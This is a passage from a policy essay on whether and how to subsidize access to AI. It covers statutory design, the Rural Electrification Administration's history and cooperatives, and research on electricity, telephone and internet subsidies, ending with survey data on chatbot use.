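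That statute would have to say what the funding must be sufficient for. At OpenAI's August 2026 prices, and with the hypothetical workloads used earlier, ten short exchanges a day with GPT-5.6 Luna would cost about 24 cents a month per person, while one agent job a day on Sol would cost $480. Covering 340 million people would cost about $1 billion a year for the first and nearly $2 trillion for the second. The first program would be about the size of Lifeline, and the second would be larger than most of the federal budget's biggest items. If Congress promised only "access to AI", both would qualify, officials would have to choose between them, and the word "sufficient" would do little to limit spending.

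So Congress would need to state the allowance's purpose in terms that a judge could apply. Helping people deal with public offices, study and look for work is specific enough to determine which spending qualifies, while "keeping Americans competitive" is too vague. Congress would also have to limit the service by amount of use, type of task or tests that a model must pass. The service could still change with the technology, since the Court accepted an evolving service in 2025, but the law should include the criteria for changing it.

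Kagan could point to particular groups that the telephone fund served, but a universal allowance goes to everybody, so naming the beneficiaries restricts the program less. The limits on the service and its cost would therefore have to be tighter, especially as courts expect more guidance from Congress when a program affects more of the economy.

After the Supreme Court's 2025 decision, a cap on the total is prudent but not strictly necessary. Three justices wanted Congress to set a number, and a charge on AI companies or their customers would surely bring another lawsuit. Gorsuch was more confident in a fixed rate than in a cap, so a cautious drafter might include both. With those limits, the allowance might have to shrink whenever more people used it. Congress could also avoid the dispute over delegated taxation by appropriating the money from ordinary revenue, as it did for broadband in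 2021, but the program would then depend on Congress continuing to vote for it.

If the Fifth Circuit's 2026 ruling is right, Congress should also choose the administrator itself rather than leave an agency to set one up later. It could give the job to an existing department, or create a corporation in the statute and list its powers. If AI companies had seats on the corporation's board, the coal cases would matter too. Those companies would have an interest in a generous allowance and in certification rules that kept rivals out, so a government official would need the final say on both. Gorsuch noted that companies and groups with a financial stake in universal service already dominate USAC's board. Some outside briefs in the 2025 case argued that this violates due process, but the Court did not reach that question.

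A law that met all these conditions could be fairly short. Congress might direct the Secretary of Commerce to give each resident over 16 up to $5 of AI use a month, for text models that pass listed tests. The same law would cap the total cost at $20 billion a year and create a corporation to run the program. If the law lacked the $5 limit and the cap, opponents could repeat the argument that Consumers' Research made and lost in 2025. If it left the Secretary to create the corporation without specific authorization, it would have the same defect the Fifth Circuit found in 2026.

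## How did the Rural Electrification Administration bring power to farms?

In 1935 fewer than 11% of American farms got electricity over a line from a power plant serving many customers. Engineers had known since 1915 how to send power 100 miles, far enough to reach most farms, according to *Rural Lines-USA* (1966), the Rural Electrification Administration's own history. Some utilities would extend a line into the country, but they usually charged the farmers $2,000 to $3,000 a mile to build it. Rural customers in the 1920s also paid about twice the city rate for power, according to Malone's *Commonalities* (2001), which compares rural electrification with rural internet access.

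Utilities doubted that farms would use enough electricity to cover the cost of the lines. In the 1920s an industry-backed committee ran a six-mile line to 20 farms near Red Wing, Minnesota, and equipped ten of them with nearly every electric appliance then made. The farmers reported lower operating costs, but according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, they got their electricity free. If so, the experiment showed that electricity was useful on a farm, but not that farmers would pay what it cost.

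A few groups of farmers built lines themselves. Ten farms in Howard County, Nebraska, split the $6,000 cost of a six-mile line, bought power wholesale from a local utility and charged themselves 5 cents a kilowatt-hour (enough to light a 100-watt lamp for ten hours), according to *Rural Electrification Before REA* by NRECA, the trade association of electric cooperatives. This was close to the model that later spread across the country, except that each farm had to pay $600 upfront.

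### From power companies to cooperatives

Morris Cooke, an engineer who had led Pennsylvania's rural power program, thought credit could solve that problem. In a 1934 report to the federal government, he estimated that a rural line would cost $500 to $800 a mile, including transformers and meters. He wrote that three customers on a mile of line could pay it off over 20 years at 4% interest for about a dollar a month each. That is correct for a line costing $500 a mile, but at $800 a mile each customer would pay $1.64 a month.

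President Franklin Roosevelt created the REA on 11 May 1935 as an unemployment measure and soon put Cooke in charge. Roosevelt (1935), in *Executive Order 7037*, gave the agency $75,000 for administration and told it to hire people on relief where feasible. Cooke wanted a lender that could use skilled workers wherever it found them, and in August Roosevelt issued new rules that turned the REA into something like a bank.

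Cooke first hoped to lend to private utilities, which already had the engineers and the power plants. He offered them cheap loans in return for rates that farmers could afford, according to Asterisk's *How Co-ops Electrified America*. In July the companies proposed building lines at $1,356 a mile. NRECA's *The IOUs Showed Their Cards Early* describes Cooke's disappointment with that figure and with the rates the companies would charge. The companies also did not want the government to control those rates, while Congress was already passing a law to break up the big utility holding companies. An industry committee reported that very few farms with a major use for electricity still lacked it, although 89% of farms had no service at the time.

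The first nine REA projects cost an average of $941 a mile to build, well below the companies' figure but above the top of Cooke's range.

The REA's first four loans went to three cooperatives and one town. Cooke later recalled that by December 1935 it was clear the industry would not use a substantial part of the money, and farm organizations had become the main borrowers.

Congress wrote this preference for public bodies and non-profits into law in the Rural Electrification Act of 20 May 1936. According to Malone, the Act authorized $410 million over ten years. The REA could lend for up to 25 years, at an interest rate tied to the rate on the government's long-term debt. The loans could pay for power plants, lines, household wiring and appliances. Loans for lines and power plants had to serve rural people without central-station service, and "rural" excluded any town of more than 1,500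 residents. The Administrator also had to certify that the borrower could repay on time.

### How farmers built a system

The REA left it to local people to start a project. In one western state in 1939, ten men advertised in the county paper for "all who want electricity", and so many people came to the courthouse that the meeting had to move to a larger hall. An REA representative told them to sign up members at $5 each and said the agency would probably lend them money if they found three members for every mile of line.

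The ten men marked the members' homes on county road maps, drew lines between them and went out in pairs to visit the farms along them. Some people didn't want to join because they feared getting into debt to the government, and $5 was a lot of money. An organizer in South Carolina sometimes took $2 in cash and a note for the rest. The teams learned to make their case with the farmer's wife in the room, because she often paid while her husband was still arguing.

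The group then had to form a corporation, elect directors, and hire a lawyer and an engineer. Many states had no law under which an electric cooperative could organize. The REA's lawyers drafted a model law in 1937, and 23 states had removed legal barriers to cooperatives by 1940. The model law exempted cooperatives from the state commissions that regulated other utilities, on the theory that customers who own their utility do not need protection from it.

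Members also had to let the line cross their land for free, because the REA would not let cooperatives use loan money to buy rights-of-way from members. By 1941, cooperatives had collected more than a million of these permissions, some from farmers who suspected they were mortgaging their property to the Treasury.

After the REA approved the loan, contractors built the line. The cooperative bought power wholesale, sold it to members and used their payments to repay the government. Many members read their own meters, so cooperatives needed fewer staff. The REA grew from 99 employees in 1935 to 788 in 1939 because most of its borrowers had never run a utility and needed help with almost everything.

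Some farms were still too far from the line. One Georgia farmer learned that an extension would cost him $165. He moved his house across the fields for $50 instead and came back a week later with his $5.

### Cheaper lines

Before the REA, a mile of rural line cost $1,500 to $2,000 to build. By 1939, REA borrowers were paying less than $825 a mile on average. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Rural Electrification Administration in Minnesota* gives a lower figure of $600 for that year.

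The largest saving the agency describes came from stronger wire, which could hang across longer gaps, so a mile of line needed about 18 poles instead of 30. Engineers also left off the crossarms that carried wires on city poles, and standardized much of the equipment. Construction worked like an assembly line, with crews moving along the route. One crew threw out a stake every 300 feet, the next dug holes, and others followed to fit the hardware, raise the poles and string the wire. The crews could build three miles of line on a good day.

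The REA's light lines seem to have survived one severe storm better than telephone lines did. In the winter of 1938, the heaviest sleet storm in local records hit eastern Iowa, bringing down more than 5,000 telephone poles and breaking telephone wires in over 200,000 places. The REA's lines had 200 breaks and one snapped pole, though 17 miles of poles fell over and had to be put back up. These are the agency's own figures, and they don't include how many miles of each kind of line the storm hit, but the difference is very large.

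### One cooperative's accounts

Farmers in Douglas County, Minnesota, incorporated a cooperative in November 1935. In July 1936 it borrowed $50,000 from the REA to build 56 miles of line, or about $893 a mile. The interest rate was 2% according to the Minnesota Historical Society, but according to the REA's history, rates before 1944 were higher, at up to 3%. At 3% over 25 years, with equal annual payments, the cooperative would have owed about $2,871 a year.

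With three members per mile of line, the cooperative would have 168 members, and each would pay $1.42 a month toward the loan. The rest of the table's budget assumes a wholesale price of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour and uses retail rates proposed in studies for Cooke: $1 for the first 10 kilowatt-hours each month, 3 cents each for the next 40, and 2 cents each after that. Average use on REA lines reached 50 kilowatt-hours a month in December 1939.

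| Case | Monthly bill | Loan payment | Wholesale power | Left for repairs, staff and other costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 members a mile, 50 kWh each | $2.20 | $1.42 | $0.50 | $0.28 |
| 3 members a mile, 100 kWh each | $3.20 | $1.42 | $1.00 | $0.78 |
| 2 members a mile, 50 kWh each | $2.20 | $2.14 | $0.50 | −$0.44 |

The first row is barely workable, and the third loses money even before repair costs. Douglas County's first 45 farms got power in September 1937. If they had remained the only customers, the loan alone would have cost each of them $5.32 a month.

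A cooperative could escape this squeeze by selling more electricity over the same wire. If members doubled their use, the money left for running the system would nearly triple. So the REA worked to create demand. Its group plans cut the cost of wiring a farm from about $70 to about $55, and manufacturers offered a package of nine light fixtures for $18. Over its first 30 years, the REA also lent cooperatives about $46.5 million that members could use for wiring, plumbing and appliances. From 1938 it toured 20 states with a tent show of electric farm equipment, known as the "REA circus".

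Within a year of getting power, 84% of the members of one new cooperative had bought irons and radios, while only 20% had bought refrigerators. By 1965 average household use on REA lines was about 450 kilowatt-hours a month, nine times the figure for 1941.

### Area coverage and the 1944 law

A utility that wants the best return builds where farms are close together and stops where they thin out. The REA instead promoted area coverage, which meant serving everyone in a district and spreading the cost over all of them. On the Douglas County figures, a mile of line costs $4.27 a month in loan payments. Six customers on one mile would pay 71 cents each, while a single customer on the next would pay the full $4.27. If all seven share the cost of both miles equally, each pays $1.22, which is a cross-subsidy among members of the same cooperative.

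Area coverage only works if there are enough customers on the densely populated miles of line to support the sparse ones. It was a goal in the 1930s, but in practice a line had to cover its costs. At the end of the Second World War, about 2.5 million farm families still had no electricity, most of them in more sparsely populated districts.

In 1944 Congress passed the Pace Act, which made the REA's lending authority permanent, fixed interest at 2% on old and new loans, and extended the maximum term to 35 years. For every $1,000 borrowed, the annual payment fell from about $57 (at 3% over 25 years) to $40. With these lower payments, and the same bills and running costs as in the first row of the table, the Douglas County cooperative could have covered its costs with just over two members per mile instead of three. The fixed rate also made the loans a clearer subsidy whenever the government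 paid more than 2% to borrow.

The REA made its first loans for thinly settled parts of the Great Plains and the West in the year ending June 1946, and from 1950 its loan contracts included a pledge of area coverage. The share of farms with central-station service rose from about 30% in 1940 to 78% in 1949 and more than 98% by the mid-1960s. Low customer density remained a handicap for cooperatives, which had six customers per mile of line in 1998, compared with 33 for investor-owned utilities.

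### Spite lines

Private utilities became more interested in farmers once cooperatives were about to serve them. After a cooperative formed, a utility sometimes put up a line almost overnight, alongside or directly across the cooperative's planned route. Cooperatives called these "spite lines".

A spite line could ruin a cooperative's plan even if it reached only a few farms. The REA could lend only for service to people without central-station power, so a cooperative could not use its loan to serve farms that the utility had connected first. If a utility took one in three of Douglas County's potential members, the cooperative would move from the first row of the table to the third, and the families farthest from the road would also lose their chance of service. The REA's history describes the tactic as frequent but gives no count, and the agency was not neutral. In 1966 it still listed legal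 protection of service territories among the cooperatives' unfinished struggles.

Farmers on a spite line still got electricity, so part of the REA's effect came through competition. An account of the agency's first year, reproduced by ExplorePAHistory, credited it with showing utilities "a mine of hidden profit" in rural service. A newspaper report from about 1940, *25 Per Cent of Farms Have Electric Service*, put the number of electrified farms at 1.7 million, up from 743,954 in 1935. The REA had connected 400,000 of them. More than half of the increase therefore came from other suppliers, although some of them would presumably have built more lines anyway as the Depression eased. These figures also cast doubt on Malone's statement that REA cooperatives were serving 1.5 million farms by the end of 1938, which looks more like a total for all suppliers.

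### Wholesale power

A cooperative that owned its own lines still depended on the power companies for electricity. A supplier that charged too much could undo most of the advantage of a cheap loan. In the example above, raising the wholesale price from 1 cent to 1.6 cents would use up all 28 cents left for running the system.

The cooperatives responded by generating their own power, or at least by becoming able to. The REA would lend for a power plant when there was no adequate supply, when the plant's power would be cheaper than existing suppliers', or when the cooperative's security depended on it. The first plants were small, usually diesel, and expensive to run. Groups of cooperatives then formed "generation and transmission" cooperatives, which owned larger plants and sold power to their members. The REA approved its first loans to two of these, both in Iowa, in December 1936, and a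 federal court upheld the right to form them in 1938. Some owned no facilities and only bargained for power on behalf of several cooperatives.

Most cooperatives continued to buy power rather than generating their own. In 1964, REA-financed systems bought about 82% of their power from outside suppliers, including federal agencies and city utilities as well as private companies.

Generation also brought much larger risks. In the 1970s many generation cooperatives invested in nuclear plants, whose costs soared after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By 1996 the government had agreed to write off about $1.9 billion that three of the cooperatives owed, according to *A Question of Power* (Leifermann and Wehner, 1996). Malone puts the default rate on REA loans at under 1%, and at the end of 1964 only one borrower was more than 30 days behind. But a default rate is a poor measure of the cost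 to taxpayers if a few very large loans go bad, or if the lender forgives debt before the borrower defaults.

### Telephones

In October 1949 Congress extended the program to rural telephones. The Rural Electrification Administration could then lend to companies and cooperatives that wanted to run phone lines into areas without adequate service.

The telephone program shows how a rural subsidy can outlast its original purpose. Leifermann and Wehner report that in 1990 about a quarter of the agency's telephone lending went to five holding companies that had bought small telephone cooperatives serving suburbs. An area once classified as rural stayed eligible regardless of later changes in its population or income.

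### Who controls the cooperatives?

Electric cooperatives are formally democratic. Members elect a board at an annual meeting, and the board sets rates and hires a manager. The REA's guidelines called for one vote per member, regardless of electricity use, and for political, religious and racial neutrality. Elections matter more in cooperatives than in most organizations because the model law exempted them from state regulation. According to Smith's *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* (2026), only seven states could fully regulate how cooperatives served their members as of 2020.

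From early on, rural electrification was not racially neutral in parts of the South. In *Race, Space, and Electric Power*, Harrison (2016) found in the records of a 1934 state survey that North Carolina planners used race to adjust their forecasts of how much electricity people would buy. It is uncertain how much this changed the routes of the lines. White landowners later dominated many cooperative boards in the Black Belt, a band of poor rural counties from Virginia to Louisiana with large Black populations.

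Researchers have counted the directors several times:

- In twelve Southern states, 2% of directors were Black, against about 24% of the population in the areas served, according to Pace (1984), in *Southern Electric Cooperatives Still Segregated*.
- In 78 cooperatives serving Black Belt counties in 1995, 9.1% of directors were Black, against 25.8% of residential customers. Leifermann and Wehner took these figures from forms that the cooperatives filed with the government.
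- In a 2021 study of 313 Southern cooperatives that Smith cites, 6.3% of directors were Black, against 20% of the population of the twelve states. That comparison is rougher, because it includes cities that cooperatives don't serve.

The studies cover different cooperatives, so they do not form a clear trend. *Beyond Backward* (2022), by the campaigning organization ACORN International, extended the count to the whole country and concluded that the problem was national.

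Black members made up 35.2% of the people at annual meetings, a larger share than among customers, so lack of interest does not explain the 1995 figures. Proxies, signed forms that let someone else cast a member's vote, are a better explanation, at least for some boards. At one meeting of the Twin Counties cooperative in Mississippi, nine members were present, and the manager held 569 proxies, 270 of them valid, which he used to re-elect the board. In 1983 the Southern Regional Council, a civil rights organization, helped members challenge the boards of 21 cooperatives. At Twin Counties, about 200 supporters of the challengers attended, but the challengers lost by 1,909 votes to 189. The campaign won only one of the 21 contests, at Dixie Electric in Louisiana, where bills later fell. Leifermann and Wehner were writing for the Council, which ran the campaign, but bias on their part would not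 easily explain the vote counts.

Few members of any race take part. In 1995, only 3.1% of members at 77 Black Belt cooperatives attended their annual meeting. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016) used federal data for 2006 to 2011 and found turnout below 10% at more than 70% of cooperatives nationwide. Newer national figures are scarce, but Groundwork Center's *Voting has begun for boards of Rural Electric Co-ops* describes turnout in northern Michigan as often below 10%. Reported turnout can also overstate participation. A Missouri cooperative regularly reported more than 90%, apparently because a board committee could vote on behalf of members who had once used a proxy ballot and did not return a new one.

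Smith points to other defects in the rules. In practice, many cooperatives give one vote to each meter, so four adults who share a meter share one vote, while a business with several meters may have several votes. If too few members attend for a quorum, the sitting directors often keep their seats. Smith did not survey bylaws nationally, so it is unclear how many cooperatives have each rule.

A manager in Mississippi called poor attendance "a vote of confidence in the board". That may be partly right. The chairman of the Kauai cooperative in Hawaii, where turnout averaged 31%, says that more people vote when prices are high or an issue is contentious. Members can also eventually remove a bad board, as they did at Pedernales Electric in Texas after a scandal over money the manager had taken, though that also took lawsuits, bad press and pressure from legislators. Low turnout is common in other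 kinds of cooperative too, where studies have found that 1% to 5% of members participate. But members who dislike how a food cooperative is run can shop elsewhere, while a farm served by an electric cooperative usually has no other supplier, and in most states no regulator has full power over the cooperative.

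## What did subsidized telephones and electricity achieve?

More than 98% of American farms had electricity by the mid-1960s, but that figure doesn't show how much the REA contributed. Power companies would have reached some of those farms anyway, and a family with a new connection might have gained little from it. To judge a subsidy, we need to know how many people it connected who would otherwise have gone without, how much they gained, and what the public paid for each of them, but few studies measure all three.

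### The REA's first five years

In *Flip the Switch*, Kitchens and Fishback (2013) studied 1,377 American counties with fewer than 20,000 people. They compared changes over the 1930s in counties that received more REA loans per farm with changes in those that received less or none. Because the REA favored places near existing power lines, which were cheaper to serve, they adjusted for distance from the grid. They also adjusted for other New Deal spending. As a check, they tested whether the REA loans were correlated with how counties had changed in the 1920s, before the REA existed, and found that after the adjustments they were not.

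The average loan was $77 per farm in 1967 dollars, and it raised the value of output per farm by about 5%, mostly by limiting its fall during the Depression. Land also lost less value, and infant mortality was about 4% lower than it would otherwise have been. Retail sales per person rose by about 3%, but the other effects outside farming were generally small, and the loans had no clear effect on population. This is good evidence that the loans helped farming within a few years, but it doesn't show how much a single farm gained from being connected, because the county figures combine farms with and without power.

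The number of farms that the REA connected is hard to establish. Kitchens and Fishback credit its lines with more than 956,000 by 1940. The newspaper report from about 1940 gives almost the same number for the increase from all suppliers, but attributes only 400,000 of those farms to the REA. Kitchens and Fishback also describe a typical project, in which a $230,000 loan served 800 customers, three-quarters of them farms. At that rate, the $227 million lent in the first five years would have paid for about 590,000 farm connections once all the lines were in service. None of these figures accounts for farms that power companies would have connected without the REA, or for farms that the companies connected only because a cooperative was coming.

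The loans cost the public little, and borrowers repaid nearly all of the early ones. A cooperative with a typical loan paid about 3% interest, when farm mortgages cost about 5%. Over 25 years, that difference was worth $43,389 at the time of the loan, or 19% of the amount borrowed. For a cooperative with 800 customers, the subsidy was about $54 per customer, or roughly $850 in 2010 dollars. If half of those customers would have gotten power from another supplier anyway, the cost per additional customer was $108 in the dollars of the time. Both figures leave out the REA's engineering and legal help.

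### Gains that took decades

*Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017) followed 2,162 rural counties from 1930 to 2000. More than 600 large power plants opened between 1930 and 1960. Utilities built them mainly to supply cities, but rural areas near a new plant tended to get electricity sooner. Lewis and Severnini therefore compared similar counties in the same state, some of which a new plant had brought much closer to a source of power.

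Up to 1960, electricity kept more people on farms and raised farm output. Manufacturing jobs fell by about as much as farm jobs rose, so total employment hardly changed, and pay per worker did not clearly rise. But land and houses became more valuable. From those prices, Lewis and Severnini infer that the average farm would have given up 24% of its annual income to have electricity. They attribute 60% of the benefit to better homes rather than more productive farms. Wages don't reflect household improvements such as a pump that saves a family from walking a mile a day for water.

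The 24% figure is less reliable than it looks. Having a power plant ten miles closer raised the share of farms with electricity by about a third of a percentage point and the value of farmland by about 0.45%. To estimate the value of electricity itself, Lewis and Severnini divide the increase in land value by the increase in the share of farms with electricity. If a nearby plant raised land prices in any other way, even slightly, the division would magnify that effect about 300 times. It is believable that electricity raised farmland values, since farmers plainly wanted it, but I would not put much weight on the exact percentage.

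The longer comparison is between counties where access to electricity improved most in the 1930s and counties where it improved most in the 1940s and 1950s. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1930. By 2000 the early counties had 15% more people and 18% more jobs, even though the late counties had had electricity for about 40 years. Most of the extra jobs were in shops, construction and services. People may have settled in one county rather than another, so the 18% difference can't be read as a national gain in jobs. Lewis and Severnini think that early electricity influenced where new suburbs grew. Their study measures distance from power plants, not REA loans, so it is more direct evidence for the benefits of early electrification than for any particular way of paying for it.

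### Cheap connections in poor villages

Later studies in poorer countries have had better designs and more discouraging results. For *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019) worked with Kenya's rural electrification agency in 150 communities that already had a transformer. A connection normally cost $398, and about 95% of households there still had none. The agency randomly chose 75 of the communities and gave about 15 households in each an eight-week offer to connect for $284, $171 or nothing, depending on the community. Households in the other 75 communities faced the regular price.

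In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, nearly every household offered a free electricity connection accepted it. At $171, 23.7% accepted, at $284 about 7% did, and at the regular price 1.3% did. From these choices, they estimate that a connection was worth an average of $147 to a household. Supplying one cost an average of $1,226 in the experiment, and would have cost $739 even if the whole community had connected at once.

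Some households wanted electricity but couldn't find the money in time. In a survey before the offers, 57.6% said they would pay $171 for a connection, but only 27.2% said they would if they had to pay within six weeks. Based on the answers without a deadline, the average value of a connection is about $447, three times the first estimate but still well below the cost.

Lee and colleagues then surveyed the households about 16 and 32 months after connection. Those offered free connections spent only about $2 a month more on electricity than the control group. The researchers found no detectable gains in assets, consumption, health or children's test scores, though people worked somewhat more hours and reported greater life satisfaction. On a combined index of economic outcomes, the effect was 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.12. That rules out a large average gain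 over this period but not a modest one. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a whole village and its businesses get power, because the agency made offers to only a minority of households in each place.

India's national electrification program began in 2005, covered more than 400,000 villages, and supplied power for businesses and public buildings as well as homes. In its first wave, a village qualified only if it had a neighborhood of at least 300 people. *Out of the Darkness and into the Light* (Burlig and Preonas, 2024) compared villages just above that cutoff with villages just below it. It also compared districts in the first wave with districts that joined later or not at all.

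The program connected about one in seven households without power in first-wave districts. After three to five years, Burlig and Preonas could rule out increases in spending per person of more than 2% in villages near the cutoff and more than 8% across first-wave districts. Most households without power remained unconnected, so Burlig and Preonas also estimated the effect of connecting everyone. Over 20 years, the estimated annual return on the investment was 0% in a village of 300 people, 13% in a village of 1,000 and 33% in a village of 2,000. A common standard for a worthwhile project is 10% to 12%.

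Larger villages did better partly because each connection cost less, and Burlig and Preonas found signs of business growth only in those villages. But the 33% return is uncertain. The program raised the share of households with electricity in the larger villages by only 4.3 percentage points, so the estimate for full electrification multiplies the measured effect by about 23. Plausible effects on spending range from a substantial fall to more than a tripling. A separate calculation, based on how much electricity households used, also showed better results in the larger villages, which makes the general pattern more credible than the exact return.

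### Why the electricity studies disagree

Dinkelman (2010), in *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, found a much larger benefit in South Africa. She studied rural communities in KwaZulu-Natal between 1996 and 2001, when the national utility was connecting homes for free. To separate the effect of electricity from the politics of where to send it, she used the slope of the land to predict which communities got power early, since lines are cheaper to build on flat land. Electricity raised women's employment by 9.5 percentage points within five years, while the rise for men was not statistically significant. Households had moved from wood to electric cooking and lighting, which probably freed some of women's time for paid work.

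The method works only if slope affects jobs through electricity alone. Bensch, Gotz and Peters (2020), in *Effects of rural electrification on employment*, re-examined the data and found that slope was related to employment even in places that had not received electricity. Slope also affected roads and only weakly predicted who got power. These serious problems make the 9.5-point estimate a poor basis for expecting similar gains elsewhere. Some of the disagreement between the South African and Kenyan findings may therefore come from the methods rather than the countries.

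Some of the remaining difference between the Kenyan and American results comes from how long each study ran, because a study that ends after two years will miss most of what people eventually do with electricity. The last Kenyan survey came less than three years after connection, while the American comparison covered 70 years. *Leaping or creeping up the energy ladder* (Dinkelman, Collinson and colleagues, 2024) tracked 36 South African villages for 15 years. Although the basic connection was free, it took 4 to 14 years after the grid arrived for half of households to own appliances such as stoves, televisions and refrigerators.

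But waiting may not be enough to raise adoption or use. Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues, in *Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, followed 41 communities that had received the grid up to ten years earlier. Nearly half of the households still had no connection. Connected households used little electricity, and their use had not grown.

Appliances cost money that poor families often can't borrow. In the South African villages, households with a public-sector worker bought appliances much faster than households with similar incomes from other sources. Dinkelman and colleagues suspect that a reliable government wage made it easier to get credit. American farmers in the 1930s could get federal loans for appliances and wiring as well as for power lines. They also had obvious ways to earn money from electricity, such as machines that halved the labor of milking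 and cold tanks that kept milk from spoiling.

The early American results are closer to Kenya's than they first appear, because local incomes did not clearly rise in the short run in either country. The countries differed more in how much people wanted the service. Kenyan households would make a one-time payment averaging $147, while American farmers would have paid a large part of their income every year, if the land-price estimate is even roughly right. Differences in how much electricity people used probably explain much of this gap. Lee and colleagues calculate that a connection supplying 10 kilowatt-hours a month, about what the newly connected Kenyan households used, is worth $98 to $293 over its life. At 190 kilowatt-hours a month, the average in Nairobi, it is worth $1,857 to $5,572, well above the cost of supplying it.

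Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) later reviewed this research in *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development* and concluded that household connections alone do not bring meaningful gains. They suggest pairing connections with other support that lets people do more with power. The evidence on appliances is consistent with this, though few of these studies directly compared connections with and without such support.

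### Telephones and the internet

Telephone subsidies had less room to increase access, because more than nine in ten American households already had a phone when Congress created the modern fund in 1996. In *The "State" of Universal Service*, Gregory Rosston and Bradley Wimmer (2000) used data on prices, costs and subscriptions to simulate ending high-cost support. They predicted that the number of households with a telephone would fall by only about half of one percent. Their estimate covers the effect of raising prices after the lines had been built, so it doesn't measure how many of those lines earlier subsidies had made possible.

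Discounts for poor households did more. *Low-Income Demand for Local Telephone Service* (Daniel Ackerberg and three co-authors, 2009) compares places with different local prices and discounts. It estimates that without Lifeline's monthly discount and Link Up's installation discount, the share of low-income households with a phone would have been about 4 percentage points lower. Link Up was the more cost-effective of the two, probably because an installation discount goes only to households starting service, while a monthly discount also goes to those that have had a phone for years. The study covers landlines around 2000, and the effect on today's mobile and broadband customers could differ.

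E-Rate had the largest measured effect on access. *The Impact of Internet Subsidies in Public Schools* (Austan Goolsbee and Jonathan Guryan, 2006) followed California's public schools from 1996 to 2000, using the larger discounts for poorer schools to estimate how schools responded to price. By 2000, California had about two-thirds more classrooms with internet connections than it would have had without the program. Goolsbee and Guryan found no statistically significant effect on several kinds of test scores. The connections were only a few years old, and tests may miss some of what students learn online, so this is weak evidence about the long run. It does show that wiring classrooms was not enough to raise test scores quickly.

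In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, proposed ending the High Cost program and giving low-income households a $30 monthly voucher for any broadband service, at a cost of about $3.4 billion a year. *How the Universal Service Fund Can Better Serve Consumers While Spending Less* attributes only 3% of the digital divide to missing infrastructure, and most of the rest to price and to people choosing not to subscribe. The report is an argument for reform, not an evaluation, and it doesn't estimate how many voucher holders would be new subscribers. But ITIF agrees with the older telephone studies that money tied to low income probably connects more people than money tied to rural companies.

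### The cost of raising the money

Raising money for a subsidy also imposes costs on the economy. In *Taxation by Telecommunications Regulation* (1998), the MIT economist Jerry Hausman studied the charge on long-distance calls that paid for E-Rate. He estimated that raising $2.25 billion a year this way would cost the economy another $2.36 billion, or about $1.05 for every dollar raised.

The extra loss comes from calls that people no longer make. Suppose a minute of long distance costs 5 cents to carry but sells for 15 cents, and the difference helps pay for local service. A new charge of 1 cent leads a customer to cut her calls from 100 minutes to 95, so the fund collects 95 cents. Each of the five minutes she gave up was worth at least 15 cents to her and would have cost only 5 cents to provide, so at least 50 cents of value is lost. Hausman's estimate is higher, but the loss arises in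 the same way. It was large because the new charge was added to a price already far above cost.

Most Americans now pay a flat rate for calls, so the universal service charge probably discourages fewer individual calls than it did in 1998. But the contribution factor is also much higher than it was then. ITIF adds that a charge on something businesses buy raises their costs and then their prices. It would fund the programs from general taxes instead, at a rate it estimates to be below 0.1%. Spreading the charge over a larger base does mean it discourages less activity overall, although income taxes discourage some activity too.

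### What carries over to later technologies

Governments have found it easier to connect people than to improve their lives. In a Kenyan trial, nearly every household offered a free electricity connection accepted it, and California's schools connected their classrooms to the internet, but neither the families' living standards nor the students' scores measurably improved in the first few years. The Center for Global Development's *Cutting Through the Noise* applies the Kenyan result to AI and suggests delivering it through ordinary phone calls, which many very poor households already pay for. About 85% of the control households in the Kenyan trial had a mobile phone. The post also cites a trial in Botswana in which text messages and short weekly calls improved children's learning while schools were closed. People made those calls, so the trial supports using basic phones but not necessarily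 an AI tutor.

The other problem is that a subsidy usually can't tell new users from people who would have bought the service anyway. The cost of each additional user is:

cost per additional user = subsidy per user × number of users who receive it ÷ number of additional users

In a hypothetical group of 100 low-income households, 86 would pay full price for a phone, and 90 have one with Lifeline's $9.25 monthly discount. The increase of four households matches the estimate by Ackerberg and his co-authors, but the starting figure of 86 is invented. If all 90 receive the discount, it costs $832.50 a month. That is about $208 for each of the four households that gained a phone, more than 22 times the discount. If only 30 households sign up, including all four new users, the monthly cost per new user falls to about $69.

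The $9.25 that goes to each of the other households still helps a poor family pay for something else. But that is an argument for income support, and it is much weaker if the subsidy goes to households of all incomes.

The share of new users varies enormously between programs:

| Program | Connections with the subsidy | Connections without it | Share that are additional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
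| Kenyan electricity at $171 | 23.7 per 100 households | 1.3 | 95% |
| E-Rate in California | about 167 classrooms | 100 | 40% |
| Lifeline, in the example above | 90 per 100 households | 86 | 4% |
| High-cost telephone support | 100 households | about 99.5 | 0.5% |

These figures come from different services and methods, so only the large differences between them are meaningful. Those differences mainly reflect how many people already had the service or were about to buy it. In Kenya, almost all the money reached new users, but most of them had little use for the electricity. Once a service is useful enough that nearly everyone wants it, most people may already be paying for it, and a general subsidy would mostly go to them.

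## Is there a gap in access to AI that a subsidy could close?

About half of American adults don't use AI chatbots, but few non-users give price as the reason. In poorer countries, the obstacle is often a lack of internet access. Price matters most to people who already use AI and want more of it, especially to run agents. A subsidy on tokens could help these users but would do little for the others.

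### Who uses AI

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people, found that 49% of US adults said they used chatbots in February 2026 and about a quarter used one daily. The marketing blog Digital Applied (2026) gives Pew's 2024 figure as 33%, though Pew has since changed the question.

Age is the clearest divide. In *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), based on the same survey, Gottfried and colleagues report that 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, against 23% of those 65 and over. Black and Hispanic adults (both 49%) were slightly more likely to use them than White adults (46%). Use also varies by education. Digital Applied cites a 2025 Brookings analysis in which 67% of college graduates had used generative AI for personal purposes, compared with 57% of all adults. Because the 57% includes graduates, the gap between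 graduates and non-graduates is wider than ten points.

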